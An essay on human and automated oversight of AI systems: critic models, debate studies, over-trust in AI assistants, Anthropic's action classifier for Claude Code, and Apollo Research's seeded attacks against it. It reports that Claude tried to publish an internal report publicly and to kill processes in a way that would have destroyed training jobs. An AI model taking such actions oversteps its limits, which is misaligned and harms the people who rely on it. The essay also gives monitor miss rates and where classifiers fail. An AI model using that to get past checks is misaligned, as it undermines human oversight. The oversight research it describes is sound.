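OpenAI trained a critic model to help programmers review code written by ChatGPT (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To create training data, people inserted faults into code by hand and described each one as if they had just found it. When programmers used the critic, other raters preferred their reviews to those of unassisted programmers more than 60% of the time. The critic sometimes reported faults that didn't exist. Programmers working with it caught about as many faults as it did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so their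 main contribution was to remove its false alarms.

A reviewer who has only one AI model's critique may be misled if that critique is wrong. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. This could make review more reliable if false claims are harder to defend than to expose, because a judge who couldn't find an error alone might recognise it once the opposing model pointed it out.

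*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether reading a debate between AI models helps people answer questions about long stories they weren't allowed to read. The models could read the stories and support their arguments with quotations, which software checked against the text. Judges who read a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. But these judges had two advantages that someone deciding whether a research plan is safe lacks: each question had two possible answers, one of which was right, and the checked quotations gave them firm evidence.

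In a later study of a harder subject, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate judged about 10% more accurately than those who talked to a single AI adviser, although the gain was much smaller for people who had started out sceptical of mainstream views. The overall gain is encouraging because the judges had strong opinions of their own, but the researchers could look up the right answers, which a reviewer of new work can't do.

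Help from an AI can also increase misplaced trust. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking whether statements written by an AI were true. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An assistant for reviewers should therefore help them find evidence and let them draw their own conclusions.

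In 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues observed that people who missed faults in an agent's code often ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the particular fault. Others misread evidence of the fault that was in front of them. These mistakes suggest that a useful critique would propose a specific test and state the result to expect if the code is right, so that the reviewer can see for herself whether the code fails.

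Longer investigations are riskier because the reviewer can't check everything the assistant reports, as METR's evaluators found at OpenAI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the problem may grow, because the errors left after training on human approval may not resemble those people are used to finding in each other's work, and because reviewers may have to get through a lot of AI-written research quickly. This argument is about future systems and still needs testing, but it is a reason not to assume that a critic that finds today's programming faults will find subtler ones in research.

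### Should software approve the routine actions?

A more radical proposal is to stop asking people about routine actions. It is most convincing for actions that people review poorly. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked about 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Asking operators about fewer actions also leaves them more time to review plans and results.

Anthropic gives examples from its own offices of the classifier stopping Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes in a way that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic selected these cases, so they show what the check can do but not how often it fails.

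Automatic checks also interrupt legitimate work. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually. This is a sensible way to avoid a deadlock, but it returns control to the user when the session is unusually difficult and they may not have looked closely at the agent's work for an hour. They would need a summary of what the classifier had blocked and why, as well as the next command.

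People are still needed for problems that nobody has described to the software. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that looks for wrong but plausible output in one working AI system. In an earlier study of 22 production incidents, people noticed about 70% of them by looking at the results as a user would, while tests and checks caught almost none of the plausible-looking failures. The observer checks every day for all known patterns of this kind, which would usually be a large improvement because similar failures had previously gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

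When the researchers tested the observer on four failures they had kept aside, it found none. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the study covers only one system, but the result suggests a reasonable division of work in which software looks for repeats of known failures and people look for new ones. Reviewers who no longer have to check for known failures have more time to look for new ones, but they still have to spend that time looking at the system's output. If the company cuts their hours because the software has taken over most of their checks, it loses the work that the software can't do.

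Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. This advice is easier to follow when there are few requests to review, and the operator is then more likely to notice an unusual one.

### Who checks the checker?

If an automatic check approves most actions, a fault in it can affect every user at once, whereas a tired operator endangers only her own project. A classifier that fails to recognise some kind of data leak, for example, will let it through everywhere. Somebody therefore has to test the classifier, and seeded errors work better for this than for testing people, who can tire of them or resent them. A developer can also run thousands through the classifier in a day. Estimating a catch rate of about 89% to within two percentage points takes about 940 seeded errors, which would be months of work for one person.

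The people who write the seeded attacks should be independent of those who built the classifier. Anthropic had Apollo Research spend two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. On this set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. Over both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Because part of the test was secret, the improvement can't come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

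The new version also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. Fixing one weakness can create another, so the developer has to repeat the old tests after every change. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, so the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

Using one AI model to check another works best if they fail in different ways. If the classifier and the agent learned from similar data, they may miss the same problems, just as a second reviewer may miss what the first one missed. A classifier from a different developer might share fewer of the agent's failures, but confirming that requires measuring how often both fail on the same seeds.

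Records of ordinary work can reveal failures that seeds don't cover. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample what their systems produce, such as changes to software, and record who reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, what faults were found and when. If a fault surfaces only after release, both the software and the people reviewing the work missed it. The companies would then report how common minor and serious faults were, and how long each kind took to find.

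These records would let a company compare work that people had reviewed with work that only software had checked. People probably review the riskier items, which would make human review look worse than it is. The company could avoid this by choosing at random which routine items also go to a person. If the items with human review have as many faults after release as the others, the company can move those reviewers to work where they catch faults.
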